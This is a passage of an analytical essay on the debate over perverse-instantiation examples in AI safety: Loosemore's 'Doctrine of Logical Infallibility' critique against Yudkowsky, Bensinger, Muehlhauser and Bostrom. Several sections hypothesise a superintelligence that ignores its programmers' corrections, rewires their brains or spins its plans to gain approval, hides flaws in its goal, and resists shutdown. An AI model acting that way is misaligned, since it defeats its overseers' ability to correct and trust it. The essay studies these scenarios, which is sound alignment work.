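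Pinker had separated intelligence from goals in a 2014 comment, quoted in the reading group's post, that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, make nearly the same point by calling intelligence and motivation "logically orthogonal axes", meaning that each can vary independently. Pinker's two claims are compatible if intelligence balances whatever goals a mind already has, but then intelligence won't supply the goals that Bostrom's machine lacks.

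Giving the machine several goals does not solve the problem either, because somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose improving people's lives scores 70 for happiness and 90 for freedom, while electrodes score 95 and 0. If the two goals count equally, improving lives wins by 80 to 47.5. If happiness has 80 per cent of the weight, the electrodes win by 76 to 74. A more intelligent machine would predict the four scores more accurately, but better predictions would not determine which weights the designers ought to have chosen.

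Sometimes the goals may not conflict. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) repeats an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which a machine that has to keep people "safe and happy" might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". This would meet both goals.

Pinker is more convincing when he says that no technologically sophisticated society would build a single-minded machine and give it power. That is a prediction about engineers, and Bostrom's examples do little to refute it. A commenter in the reading group gave it some support by pointing out that investors care about risk as well as profit, and that people juggle many modest goals, such as eating enough and looking after their families, without combining them into one number. Another commenter replied that human minds are messy products of natural selection, and that someone who designed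 a mind from scratch could give it one utility function. This reply shows that such a machine is possible, but not that anyone would choose to build it.

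## Loosemore's objection: a nanny who contradicts herself

Hibbard had argued that the smiley-face machine would be too stupid to be dangerous. Loosemore first made much the same objection to the dopamine drip, but by 2014 his objection had become that the machine would have to contradict itself.

### Too confused to take over

In a short 2012 essay, Loosemore argued that a machine unable to tell maximizing pleasure from putting everyone on a dopamine drip would misunderstand most other subtle things too. It might not know that a million amps would burn out its circuits, or which end of a weapon to point at an enemy. He concluded that a machine this confused would never have become powerful.

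The argument assumes that a machine that misunderstands one concept will usually misunderstand others. Suppose that a machine has a 90% chance of getting each everyday concept right, and that a plan to take over the world depends on 50 of them. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all 50 right is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A machine could perhaps understand everything except pleasure, but it would have to predict people in order to overcome them, and it could hardly prepare for their resistance to the dopamine drip without knowing that they object to it.

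This is a good argument against a machine that drugs people because it is confused, but it doesn't apply to one that correctly predicts they will hate the drip and gives it to them anyway.

Loosemore thought his readers had missed his point, so he restated it in the discussion of Bensinger's 2013 reply. He imagined a machine that describes in words the results it is aiming for, and whose programmers agree that its goal code matches the description. The code then calls for an action that violates everything in the description. Loosemore considered such a machine incoherent. One reader answered that the machine had never had the goal it described. It might have lied, simplified, or been too immature to describe its goal well, and the action made sense given its real goal. Loosemore protested that this changed the example, because his opponents were talking about a machine that sincerely believed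 it was making people happy. The reader replied that getting a machine to sincerely hold that goal is the hard part, so nobody is entitled to assume it at the start.

Another reader imagined a robot whose goal is to fetch a banana from behind some guards. It says it will talk to the guards or buy the banana, but if someone gives it a plasma cannon, it shoots the guards. The programmers would find this wildly inconsistent with what the robot had told them, though its goal has not changed.

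### Canonical Logical AI and the swarm

In the 2014 paper, Loosemore blamed all the examples on one idea of how to build a mind, which he called Canonical Logical AI. Such a system stores its knowledge as symbols that each stand for something in the world. Logical rules join the symbols into statements, such as "this person is happy", and derive new statements from old ones. Each statement has a degree of truth. The symbols have no inner workings that could make combinations of them behave unpredictably. A neural network may process camera images, but the core of the system has to be transparent.

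Its goals are statements of the same kind. The system breaks a goal into smaller goals until it reaches actions it can take, and it ranks outcomes with a utility function. Loosemore traced this to means-ends analysis, a method that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used around 1960. In this method, a program compares its present situation with its goal and looks for an action that reduces the difference.

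He preferred a design he called swarm relaxation. Many small elements adjust at the same time to satisfy the constraints that link them. The constraints are weak, meaning that enough of them together can override any one. A single element need not represent anything. The idea comes from connectionism, the study of networks of simple units, which David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton promoted in the 1980s.

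In a simple network of this kind, every unit j has a state sⱼ, which is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and a link of strength wᵢⱼ to unit i. Unit i adds up what its neighbours contribute:

input to unit i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × sⱼ

It switches to "yes" if the total is positive and to "no" if it is negative, and the network repeats this until nothing changes.

Suppose one unit in the network represents the judgement that a plan makes people happy. It has a link of +3 from "they feel pleasure", −4 from "they object" and +2 from "they do things they care about". Each link's weight is added if the statement is true and subtracted if it is false. The total for the drip is 3 − 4 − 2 = −3, and the negative sign means that the drip does not make people happy. The total for a plan that improves their lives is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, so that plan does. A logical system whose only rule was that people who feel pleasure are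 happy would conclude that the drip makes people happy, because the rule leaves out the other two statements.

The example also shows that the design doesn't guarantee the network will reject the drip. If the link from pleasure were +7, the total for the drip would be 7 − 4 − 2 = 1, and the network would accept it. With thousands of constraints, a mistake in any one would rarely change the result, which is an advantage of the design. But training can push many links in the same direction at once, as it would if all the happy people in the training pictures were smiling.

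Loosemore counted the working examples of each design at human level. He found none of the logical kind and about seven billion swarm relaxation systems, because he believed that human brains work that way. The count was a fair criticism of anyone who claimed to know what logical machines would inevitably do. It is less convincing as evidence that swarm systems are safe, since the seven billion include people who have knowingly done terrible things to others. Loosemore also defined swarm systems partly by the unpredictable way their elements interact, which makes it difficult to show in advance how one would behave.

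A reader in the 2013 discussion described this as a trade-off. Simple systems with few interactions are the easiest to prove things about, but they tend to collapse after a single mistake, like a theorem-prover that can prove any falsehood once it has accepted one. He thought Yudkowsky's search for provable safety was therefore risky in itself.

### The argument in six steps

Loosemore's central charge concerns what he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A machine that follows the Doctrine cannot consider that its reasoning might be wrong, whatever the evidence. It need not be certain of anything, and might give the drip plan only an 80 per cent chance of success, but it could not reconsider how it arrived at that number.

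Set out in steps, Loosemore's argument goes like this:

1. A superintelligence knows that it can make mistakes. Its more abstract concepts have blurred edges, new information may overturn what it believes, and its probabilities may be off. Its engineers may still be revising its methods. It also has to cut its searches short, so a conclusion can depend on where it happened to stop.
2. The programmers tell the machine that the drip plan is a mistake of this sort, because a design error has made it act against their intentions.
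3. The disaster follows only if the machine answers "I don't care".
4. Only a machine that follows the Doctrine would give that answer.
5. A machine that knows it is fallible and has to treat its conclusions as infallible contradicts itself.
6. A machine that intelligent would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to get rid of it, probably as a swarm relaxation system.

In the July 2014 version on the IEET website, Loosemore added that a machine that dismisses overwhelming evidence about the dopamine drip has probably done the same thing since its "childhood", and in that case it could not have learned enough to become superintelligent. This repeats the 2012 argument, except that the machine's flaw is now stubbornness instead of confusion.

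No step in Loosemore's argument mentions morality. Defenders of the examples often accuse critics of assuming that a machine will share human values. Loosemore replied that he was only holding the machine to ordinary standards of consistency, and he was right that the accusation doesn't apply to this argument.

### Is it a contradiction?

A policy of always acting on its conclusions may be a bad one for a machine that believes it sometimes makes mistakes, but the policy does not contradict that belief. The machine can even believe each of its conclusions while expecting some of them to be false, just as an author can stand by every sentence of a book and still apologize in the preface for its mistakes. If the machine has 100 independent conclusions and each is 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so at least one is probably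 false.

Loosemore warned that a contradiction at the core of a logical system would spread until it brought the system down. A contradiction can spread this way in standard logic, because any statement can be inferred from it. From "it is raining" we can infer "it is raining or the Moon is made of cheese". If we also accept that it is not raining, we must conclude that the Moon is made of cheese. But this inference requires two statements that contradict each other, and a belief and a policy are not two such statements.

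Still, the policy would be terrible, which supports Loosemore's argument nearly as well. A machine that never reconsidered anything would keep failing at its goals, including drugging people. If it could change its own design, it would have strong reason to drop the Doctrine.

He used the same diagnosis against Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who argued in 2008 that machines with goals will by default resist being switched off and gather resources at other people's expense. Loosemore wrote that only the Doctrine could make a machine so single-minded. But resources are just as useful to a machine that has doubts. Bostrom's paperclip machine keeps building computers because it can never be sure that it has counted correctly.

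### Two ways not to care

In the March 2014 paper, the machine only tells its programmers "I don't care". In the July version and the 2015 essay, Loosemore has it explain that its conclusions are correct because of the Doctrine. The argument depends on this explanation, because without it the machine might mean that the programmers are right about what they intended but that their intentions are not its goal.

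Bensinger had described such a machine in 2013, months before the paper. In his example, he wishes for a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The machine understands exactly what he means, has the power to grant the wish and does not hate him, but it has no desire to grant it.

If such a machine is possible, step 4 is false, because a machine could answer "I don't care" without following the Doctrine. The mistake is in step 2, where the programmers treat reasoning errors and design errors as the same thing. A reasoning error makes a machine worse at reaching its goal, whereas a design error may have given it a goal that its designers did not want. The machine can admit such a design error without finding any fault in its own reasoning.

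Suppose that the machine's goal is pleasure, on a scale from 0 to 100, and that improving people's lives would bring it to 70. The drip brings it to 95 if it works and to 20 if people's bodies get used to the drug. At first the machine thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of that, so the expected pleasure is

0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 20 = 91.25,

and it chooses the drip. Then the programmers show it medical data, and it raises the 5 per cent to 60. The expected pleasure falls to

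0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 20 = 50,

and the machine drops the plan. It has listened to evidence, admitted a mistake and changed its mind, so it does not follow the Doctrine. But if the programmers tell it only that they never wanted a drip, the chance that the drug works stays the same, the expected pleasure is still 91.25, and the machine goes ahead.

People are in a similar position with regard to evolution. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and plenty of people who understand this perfectly well use contraceptives. They have not made an error in reasoning. (The comparison is imperfect, because evolution never intended anything and cannot complain.)

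Step 6 also looks different now, because a machine that redesigns itself has to judge the new design by some standard, and its only standard is its present goal. It might well drop the Doctrine and adopt swarm relaxation in order to become better at producing pleasure. Loosemore expected the redesigned machine to give final authority to its checking code, which compares its plans with what the programmers say they intended, but the demand for consistency doesn't require that. He seems to have become a little less sure himself. In the abstract of March 2014 the machine would "make itself safe", but in 2015 it would only become less unstable "and (probably) safer".

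His July version on the IEET website has a more plausible account, in which engineers have the machine help redesign itself long before it has access to dopamine. At that stage they could still correct the goal, but they would have to find the fault themselves, since a machine that acts to preserve its goal has no reason to point it out. In the same version, Loosemore also predicts that the contradiction would paralyse the machine, and that the logical design would never reach human intelligence anyway. Any of these outcomes would be reassuring, but the prediction of paralysis conflicts with the redesign account, because a paralysed machine could not help redesign itself.

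Loosemore also objected to how the word "intelligent" was being used. In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed measuring intelligence by how well an agent achieves its goals in a wide range of environments. Loosemore argued that this lets people call the drip machine intelligent when anyone using the word normally would not. He may be right about the word, but the machine would do the same harm whether or not it counted as intelligent.

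### Why the first program matters

Bensinger saw a problem with the obvious plan of programming an AI in advance to adopt our values once it is clever enough to understand them. The programmers have to write that instruction into the seed AI as working code before anybody can define the values exactly. They therefore have to describe the values by signs they believe to be reliable, and if one of those signs is slightly wrong, the superintelligence will pursue the wrong goal.

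Bensinger compared three plans. Programmers could write human values into the machine themselves, program it to find out what people value and satisfy that, or program it to follow the real meaning of any instruction and then tell it in plain English to satisfy our values. He took Loosemore's argument to point to the third plan, which he thought added another stage at which things could go wrong. Working out what sentences mean might turn out to be thousands of separate problems. Even a machine that understood an instruction perfectly could carry it out in a way that ignored everything the speaker had taken for granted.

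Loosemore said he had not proposed this or any other system of motivation, because he was only examining other people's claims. This is partly fair, but he also claimed that a dangerous machine would correct itself, so he needs to explain what would motivate it to do so.

Bensinger also expected intelligence to arrive before anyone had solved the problem of values, partly because more people were working on intelligence. A machine that improves itself will also tend to keep increasing its intelligence, because that helps with almost any goal, while having good values helps with hardly any other goal. He added that a machine with half-good values is at least as likely to make them worse as better when it edits them. He offered no evidence for this, and it seems doubtful if the machine's good values include wanting to get the rest right.

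### Asking before acting

Loosemore described one safeguard, checking code that requires the machine to consult its programmers before it acts. Yudkowsky liked the idea, but repeated his warning about a machine that rewires its programmers' brains to satisfy them. Loosemore asked why the machine hadn't consulted them about the rewiring.

Loosemore accused Yudkowsky of assuming without argument that efficiency comes before everything else. He wrote that designers could easily put it near the bottom of the list of priorities, and then the disaster would not happen.

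The two men were talking about different designs. If satisfaction is a number for the machine to maximize, asking permission is only one way of raising the number, and rewiring may raise it further. If permission is a condition that every plan has to meet, then

chosen action = the action a with the highest expected U(a), among those the programmers have approved.

Rewiring the programmers is itself an action, so they would have to approve it first, with their current brains. Under this rule Loosemore's objection succeeds, however high U would be after the rewiring.

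The change he called trivial still leaves some difficult work. The machine has to describe its plans to the programmers, and if getting a plan approved serves its goals, it has an incentive to make the plan sound attractive. Describing a plan is also an action, and the programmers cannot approve every sentence before they hear it. So the designers also need a rule requiring honest explanations, which is hard to write for a machine much cleverer than its listeners.

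In the 2013 discussion, Loosemore suggested making the check part of the goal itself, so that the machine would pursue it as strongly as anything else. The machine would compare each plan with the original description of the goal and shut the goal code down if they conflicted. The reader with the banana robot asked how the machine would decide what counted as a conflict. A strict test would shut the machine down whenever it tried something new, and a loose one would let some disasters through. Choosing between them requires a sense of which differences matter to people, which the programmers did not know how to write down.

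### When evidence can change a goal

In the thread under the 2015 essay, a commenter asked Loosemore to imagine programmers who define benevolence with a piece of code called B001. The machine learns that B001 is not what people mean by benevolence, and that they would have preferred a different definition, B002. The commenter asked why a machine programmed to maximize B001 would switch to B002.

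Loosemore replied that he had been using "benevolence" in its normal sense, that the gap between this sense and the code was the whole subject of his paper, and that the commenter was repeating the position the paper had demolished. This did not answer the question. Another commenter accused him of equivocation. If "benevolence" means B001, a machine that forces people onto a drip is consistent. If it has its normal meaning, nobody has shown that the machine makes any judgment about it. Loosemore called this rude and pedantic and declined to discuss it.

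Somebody else in the thread asked why a superintelligence, which would probably have a drive to find out the truth, wouldn't come to care about actual benevolence as a result. The question could have helped him. But that drive wouldn't make the machine with B001 care about benevolence, just as a historian can learn exactly what Vikings admired in a raider without wanting to raid anybody. Programmers could, however, build a machine in which such discoveries did affect the goal.

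The drip machine has two ideas of happiness. One is a fixed formula in its goal system, such as the amount of pleasure in human brains. The other belongs to its knowledge of the world and grows richer as it learns about people. They can drift apart without limit, because nothing the machine learns can change the formula. Now suppose that its goal is happiness, whatever happiness turns out to be, and that it treats the meaning of the word as a fact it does not yet know for certain. It could score an outcome o like this:

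U(o) = Σₕ P(h | evidence) × h(o)

Each h is a hypothesis about what happiness is, h(o) is how much happiness outcome o contains if h is true, and P(h | evidence) is the probability the machine assigns to h given all its evidence.

Take two hypotheses, that happiness is pleasure and that it is living a life one would choose. The following scores are invented:

| Plan | If happiness is pleasure | If it is a life one would choose |
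|---|---|---|
| Drip | 95 | 5 |
| Improve people's lives | 70 | 90 |

The machine starts out 90 per cent sure that happiness is pleasure. The drip then scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 5 = 86, and improving lives scores 72. It announces the drip, and the programmers protest that this is not happiness. The machine estimates that people would protest like this 5 per cent of the time if they meant pleasure by the word, and 90 per cent of the time if they meant a life one would choose. So the probability that happiness is pleasure falls to

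(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 1/3.

The drip now scores 35 and improving lives scores about 83, and the machine changes its plan.

For this machine, Loosemore's argument works. The protest is evidence about what its goal is, so if it answered "I don't care", it would be refusing to consider that it had made a mistake. It would be wrong by its own standards as well as ours. Yet it has explicit hypotheses, probabilities and a utility function to maximize, so it looks much more like Canonical Logical AI than like a swarm. Designers of either kind of system have to make the important choice of whether what the machine learns about happiness can affect its goal.

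A reader in the 2013 discussion had worried about goals that depend on a machine's own understanding of English. If the machine is supposed to do what it thinks a sentence means, it could change its understanding so that the sentence meant something easy to do. Another reader replied that the machine would judge this change by its current understanding and see it as a disaster. The formula has the same protection as long as the machine treats the meaning of "happiness" as something to discover, because it then gains nothing by fooling itself.

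The programmers still have to supply the hypotheses and the rule for learning from protests. If every hypothesis is some version of pleasure, protests cannot lead the machine to anything better. Using the right word in the code doesn't help by itself either. One commenter imagined a machine that finds a function called "programmersSatisfied" among its instructions. It might ignore the name, or conclude that the programmers had told it exactly what would satisfy them.

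Bensinger had anticipated this kind of solution. He wrote that if someone found code that reliably made a machine care about what its programmers really meant, that would be the solution to the problem of friendly AI. So he and Loosemore could agree that a machine like the one in the example would be much safer, but they would still disagree about whether a clever machine without such code would acquire it by itself.

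### Which machine?

In the LessWrong thread *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, one participant wrote that an AI does not expect its goal statement to be fallible. Another replied "Which AI?" and complained that people kept treating a feature of one design as a universal truth. The answer was that the statement meant only that programs execute their code, which nobody should find controversial. But a program that revises its idea of happiness after a protest is also executing its code, so the fact that programs execute their code does not show that an AI will treat its goal statement as infallible.

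The defenders' argument works only if a machine whose goal stays fixed while its knowledge grows can become powerful. Loosemore can show that disaster is avoidable by describing a machine whose goal depends on what it learns about people's intentions, or one whose programmers can veto its plans. To dismiss the examples altogether, as he wanted to, he also has to show that nobody could build a powerful machine with a fixed goal.

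His main evidence for this was that nearly sixty years of work on logical AI had failed to produce a general intelligence. That failure counts against building minds out of transparent symbols and rules, but a machine can have a fixed goal without them. The machine Hibbard proposed in 2001, for example, had no logical core and would have learned by reinforcement, but its recognizer of happiness was still fixed.

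In the 2013 discussion, someone defended Loosemore by pointing out that an exact computer copy of a human brain would count as an AI and would not follow orders in an absurdly literal way. Someone else replied that people follow orders sensibly because they usually care what the person giving the order wants. The copy would inherit this concern from the original brain, but the builders of a new kind of mind would have to find a way to put it in.

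## Were the examples read fairly? The passages compared

Loosemore believed that the machines in these examples reason badly, and their defenders believed that the machines reason well towards the wrong goal. The authors' own wording caused part of this disagreement. Somebody who invents such an example can claim at least four different things about the machine:

- The machine perceives wrongly. It cannot tell two things apart, like a camera that produces the same blur for a face and for a photograph of a face.
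- The machine draws a category wrongly. It sees that the face and the photograph differ, but it counts both as smiles.
- The machine takes words literally. It follows the wording of an instruction and ignores what the speaker took for granted, like a guest who hears "help yourself to anything in the fridge" and takes all of it home.
- The machine understands and is not moved. It could explain exactly what we meant, but its goal is something else.

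If the machine answered honestly, a few questions would show which kind of machine we had. If we showed it a human smile and a molecular smiley face, a machine that perceives wrongly would say they were the same. One that draws the category wrongly would say they were different but both smiles. If we asked what people mean by "make us smile", a literal machine could only repeat the words or give a dictionary definition. A machine that understood what we meant but wasn't motivated by it would talk sensibly about jokes and good company, but would still paralyse our faces to make us smile.

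One machine can fit more than one description, as Yudkowsky's smiley-face machine does. The network that sets its goal counts a smiley face as a smile, while the rest of the machine correctly predicts that no human would. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), a collection of short essays, Yudkowsky summed up the problem as "we get what we programmed, but not necessarily what we wanted".

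The table sorts the four main examples in this way. It also includes the Golem Genie, because Loosemore relied heavily on that passage.

| Example | Goal as stated | What the author claims | What a critic attributes to the machine | Verdict on the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley-face case | Whatever a trained network classifies as a smiling human face | It draws a category wrongly | Hibbard: it perceives wrongly | Unfair |
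| Dopamine-drip case | Maximize human pleasure | It takes words literally, to judge by Marcus's comparison with a genie | Loosemore: it takes words literally and has good intentions | Fair, except for the good intentions |
| Jars case | Maximize human happiness | Probably that it understands and is not moved, though it has motives of "benevolence" | Loosemore: it takes words literally | Fair to the wording, unfair to the argument |
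| Golem Genie | Any consistent moral theory | It takes words literally | Loosemore: it takes words literally, so it treats itself as infallible | Half fair |
| Make-us-smile case | "Make us smile" | It understands and is not moved | Pinker, on such arguments in general: it takes words literally | Unfair |

None of the passages describes a machine that perceives wrongly, so proving that a superintelligence would perceive accurately is not enough to answer any of them.

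### The satisfaction of the programmers

Loosemore's clearest misreading is of a passage about code that checks other code, in Yudkowsky's 2011 conference paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky complains that even competent programmers imagine an AI as a ghost in the machine, an agent that receives its code as instructions and reinterprets them if the programmer made a mistake. Loosemore replied that the machine needs no ghost, because one part of its program could check another. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had suggested this and called it "an extremely good idea", but thought Yudkowsky had then changed his mind.

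Loosemore next quotes Yudkowsky's example of the machine that rewires its programmers' brains. Yudkowsky discusses there the preference to "maximize the satisfaction of the programmers with the code".

Yudkowsky keeps to one position throughout this argument, though Loosemore found its "switchbacks" hard to follow. He denies that a machine comes with an agent inside it who wants to correct the code. He accepts that programmers could write code that does some of the correcting, but warns that they could write it badly.

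Loosemore retold the passage as a short drama. The machine decides to put a smiley shape into every molecule, remembers that it has to check with the programmers first, and learns that they dislike the plan. So it abducts them and rewires their brains to make them say yes. His question about why the machine hadn't consulted them first depends on this retelling.

However, the lines Loosemore quotes do not require Yudkowsky's machine to ask anyone anything, and they do not mention smiley faces. Loosemore's machine breaks its rule when it rewires people, whereas Yudkowsky's follows its preference exactly.

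Loosemore attributed the supposed disobedience to efficiency. In 2014 he suggested, with a question mark, that the machine broke the checking rule because this was more efficient. In the 2015 essay, he accused Yudkowsky outright of inserting an "Efficiency Trumps All directive". Yudkowsky does not mention efficiency in those lines. He wrote that the rewiring might fulfil the preference "more maximally", a clumsy phrase that describes how fully the preference is fulfilled, not how efficiently. Muehlhauser and Helm do write about "highly efficient methods", and Omohundro expresses the same idea in other words, so Loosemore may have carried it over from them.

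Loosemore's own description of the checking code also changed. In the 2014 version, it compares the goal code with what the programmers "said was their intention". In the 2015 version, it compares the machine's plans with what the programmers "were now saying they intended". A machine that can't tamper with the record can't change what people said in the past, but it can change what they say now. Yudkowsky's warning about rewired brains therefore applies only to the later version, and only if the machine doesn't also have to ask first.

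Still, Loosemore had a reasonable complaint. Yudkowsky chose a bad preference as his example of checking code, and a sensible engineer would prefer a rule that makes the machine ask permission. Yudkowsky showed that checking code can fail, not that it will. When a commenter suggested that a machine bound by such a rule could persuade people to agree, Loosemore answered that the programmers would have refused permission for that kind of persuasion too.

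Yudkowsky had not read his critic very carefully either. He brought up the ghost in the machine to explain Hibbard's position, which, as far as he could tell, was that no superintelligence would be stupid enough to misinterpret its code in this way. But the reply from Hibbard that Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories* is about how well engineers could build a recognizer. Hibbard does not suggest there that the machine would find and correct a mistake in its code.

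Loosemore accepted Yudkowsky's paraphrase and defended the position it described. So by 2014 the argument was about whether a machine could check its instructions, a question Hibbard had not raised in his complaint about the smiley faces.

### Does a literal machine think it is infallible?

Loosemore's reading of the Golem Genie is better supported, because Muehlhauser and Helm define its literalness in words that can mean it fails to understand a vague request. A footnote in their chapter also quotes a 1984 warning by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that we might learn too late that "our goals have been misinterpreted". The idea of a machine that misunderstands what people want was therefore not Loosemore's invention.

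But Loosemore went further and called this literalness "a clear statement of the Doctrine of Infallibility", although a literal machine can still treat its own reasoning as fallible.

Suppose you tell a golem to polish a dish. When you point out a dull patch, the golem looks, sees that it missed a bit and polishes that too, so it can reconsider a conclusion because of evidence. Then you shout that the dish is getting paper-thin, and it carries on, because you never told it to stop before the dish was gone. This golem is extremely literal, but it doesn't think it is infallible. Now imagine a butler who isn't literal at all and understands every hint, but whom nobody can correct, because when he brings the wrong coat he insists that it is yours.

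Loosemore might answer that your shouting is evidence too. It does show that you don't want a thin dish. But the golem never concluded that you wanted one, only that the dish needed more polishing, so it can accept this evidence without changing its conclusions.

Another part of the chapter gives him slightly better support. Muehlhauser and Helm have the genie enforce its moral theory without exception until the end of time. This genie never reconsiders its goal, and people who never reconsider their goals are often just as stubborn about their beliefs. But the goal is permanent because Muehlhauser and Helm stipulate that it is, and the genie doesn't have to believe the theory is correct. To reshape the universe with great precision, it would have to revise its beliefs about the world constantly.

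Loosemore reverses what Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter says about common sense. In 2015, he wrote that when a human objects to the machine's conclusions, Muehlhauser and Helm treat the objection as proof that we aren't intelligent enough to appreciate the machine's "greater common sense". The chapter describes common sense as a set of psychological adaptations that humans have and an artificial mind might lack. That possibility is a reason to worry about the machine's conclusions rather than defer to them.

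They are less clear about whether the machine knows what we mean. They write that it need not have "understanding" in the sense used by the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a program could produce perfect answers in Chinese without understanding a word. Such a machine might predict everything we would say about the drip, including our objections. They also write that great power to achieve goals would not make a machine open to moral argument, which suggests that it might understand the argument and not be moved. So the machine may not take words literally, even though the genie that stands for it does. Yudkowsky was more definite in a later note on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, where he denied ever having argued that a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand.

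### Pleasure, happiness and benevolence

Loosemore accurately quoted Marcus, whose computer is programmed to maximize human pleasure. Later in the same paper, though, the nanny is told to maximize human happiness, and in 2015 Loosemore also gave it "good intentions". Both changes make the machine look more confused than Marcus's. A dopamine drip is a sensible way to maximize pleasure, if we ignore the pharmacology, but it is a very doubtful way to make people happy and a strange thing to do out of kindness.

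The happiness and the good intentions both come from the jars case, which Loosemore treated as another version of the dopamine drip. He filled the jars with dopamine, though Muehlhauser's machine rewires people's brains and needs no drug. Combining the two examples let him use the weakest wording of one against the other.

The wording of the jars passage was weak, because Muehlhauser had originally written that the designers succeeded in making the machine benevolent. Loosemore's charge of inconsistency is much stronger against this passage than against Marcus, who never mentioned the computer's motives.

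Even so, Loosemore put the inconsistency in the wrong place. He thought a machine intelligent enough to be unstoppable could not consistently also believe that benevolence might involve forcing people to do something "violently against their will". But a machine could be both. A doctor may restrain a delirious patient out of benevolence, and even a brilliant doctor may restrain patients too often. The inconsistency is between the motive Muehlhauser gave the machine and what the machine does, and it would remain however intelligent the machine was.

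Muehlhauser wrote that the machine discovers "implications of its decision criteria" that its designers had not foreseen. He did not write that it believes anything about benevolence. Decision criteria are what the machine uses to choose between plans, in this example the amount of human happiness. His sentence therefore describes an ordinary gap between a goal and what the designers hoped it would achieve, although he opens it by claiming that there is no gap.

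MIRI later changed the motives to "superficially benevolent" ones. Loosemore made a similar change in the discussion of the 2015 essay, where he summarized his target as machines with goals that are "ostensibly favorable to humankind". Goals that only seem favourable can lead to the jars without any contradiction. If he was attacking such goals all along, the charge of inconsistency was a fair criticism of one sentence on MIRI's website, but not of the argument that the sentence introduced.

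### A network at the core

Loosemore blamed all the examples on Canonical Logical AI, his name for designs built on explicit symbols and stated goals. In 2015, he attributed the bizarre behaviour of such machines to "peculiar interpretations of forms of words". That might describe a machine instructed to "maximize human pleasure", but the smiley-face machine gets its goal from a network that learned to sort labelled pictures, so it has no form of words to interpret.

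Loosemore did allow neural networks outside the core, for example to detect visual features. But a feature detector only supplies information, such as the presence of a face on the left of the picture, and the core then determines whether the face matters. The smile network determines what the machine values, a role that Loosemore's definition reserves for goal statements.

Loosemore introduces Yudkowsky's 2011 version of the example as an AI with "a simple neural net classifier at its core". By Loosemore's own definition, a machine with that core cannot be a Canonical Logical AI, and in this respect it is more like his swarms.

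Loosemore also quotes Yudkowsky's point about the perfect smile detector but doesn't answer it. This part of Yudkowsky's argument has the least to do with design, because the detector leads to disaster whether the machine defines the category with symbols or with a network.

A narrower version of the diagnosis would hold up. Loosemore's definition also includes a utility function, and Yudkowsky's smiley-face machine does have one. Loosemore could have argued that any machine that maximizes a single number is dangerous, whatever produces the number. That argument would fit most of the examples well, and many of his opponents would have agreed. But he would have had to give up the simple contrast between dangerous symbols and safe networks.

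The design of a machine matters. In his comment on *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Colin Allen wrote that the risks may be "rather different" for a machine that reasons explicitly from the top down and one that works implicitly from the bottom up. He expected each approach to have its own kinds of technical and philosophical failure, but did not say which would be safer.

### Missing references

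Loosemore's paper of March 2014 does not cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had not come out yet. The longer essay of 2015 has the same fourteen references, so it does not cite the book either, though by then the book was out and contained a direct answer to the charge that the machine is too stupid to be dangerous.

Bensinger's 2013 essay is a more serious omission, since Loosemore had argued about it in the comments months before the symposium. Loosemore's reference list includes Marcus's online essay and Hibbard's web page, so he was willing to cite informal sources.

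The omission matters because Loosemore devotes a section to defenders' replies. In his account, they accuse critics of expecting a machine to think like a human and to share our values, and they defend their position by redefining intelligence. He cites nobody for the two accusations. Bensinger's reply, which he leaves out, comes closest to the accusation about shared values, which Loosemore dismisses because his argument never mentions human values. He couldn't have dismissed Bensinger's reply as quickly, because a machine that understands our values and pursues another goal need not be inconsistent.

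Loosemore may have left the essay out because he thought Bensinger had answered an argument he never made. That would be a good reason to omit it from a summary of his own views, but not from a survey of his opponents' best replies.

### Only illustrations?

When somebody criticizes one of these examples, its defenders often answer that it was only an illustration. In the discussion of the 2015 essay, Loosemore accused them of a bait-and-switch. He said they first suppose that the programmers have done their best to make the machine friendly, but when he proposes a fix, they object that he can't assume the programmers would install it.

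A commenter replied that the scenarios are "merely illustrative". Designers can probably guard against any particular disaster, but nobody can think of all the possible disasters in advance. The commenter also acknowledged that Loosemore was making a broader claim, that certain features would make a machine careful in general.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky had a similar quarrel in June 2006. Yudkowsky complained that Hibbard could always appeal to a "different implementation" that somehow did not have the problem. Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had not shown a general problem and was relying on examples that "fail trivially". Both had a point, because the argument can never be settled if Hibbard can always change the design and Yudkowsky can always change the disaster.

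An example that supports a general claim must also be able to count against it. Suppose we think it equally likely that the general claim is true or false, and that an example like the drip would survive criticism 80 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 40 per cent of the time if it were false. If the example survives, the probability that the claim is true rises to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 67 per cent.

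If the example collapses, the probability falls to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 25 per cent.

If the example's collapse should leave us at 50 per cent because it was only an illustration, as a defender may insist, then the example must be equally likely to survive whether the claim is true or false. Its survival would therefore leave us at 50 per cent too.

It also matters which part of the example is wrong. Marcus's mistake about how dopamine works does not weaken the general claim, so "only an illustration" is a good answer to anyone who points it out. But that answer does not address Loosemore's argument that any machine able to carry out such a plan would first correct its goal. If he was right, the example would fail even with a better drug, or with electrodes instead of a drip.

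Muehlhauser and Helm were careful about how much they concluded from their examples. They called the examples "intuition pumps", Daniel Dennett's term for thought experiments that bring out an intuition. They used them to support the claim that human values are complex and hard to specify, then drew further evidence from psychology and neuroscience. Someone could refute that claim by writing a short set of values that nobody could find a dreadful use for.

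In *Superintelligence 12*, the leader of the reading group suggested researching under what circumstances we could be confident that a goal has no perverse instantiation. If the defenders could describe those circumstances, critics would know what they had to build.

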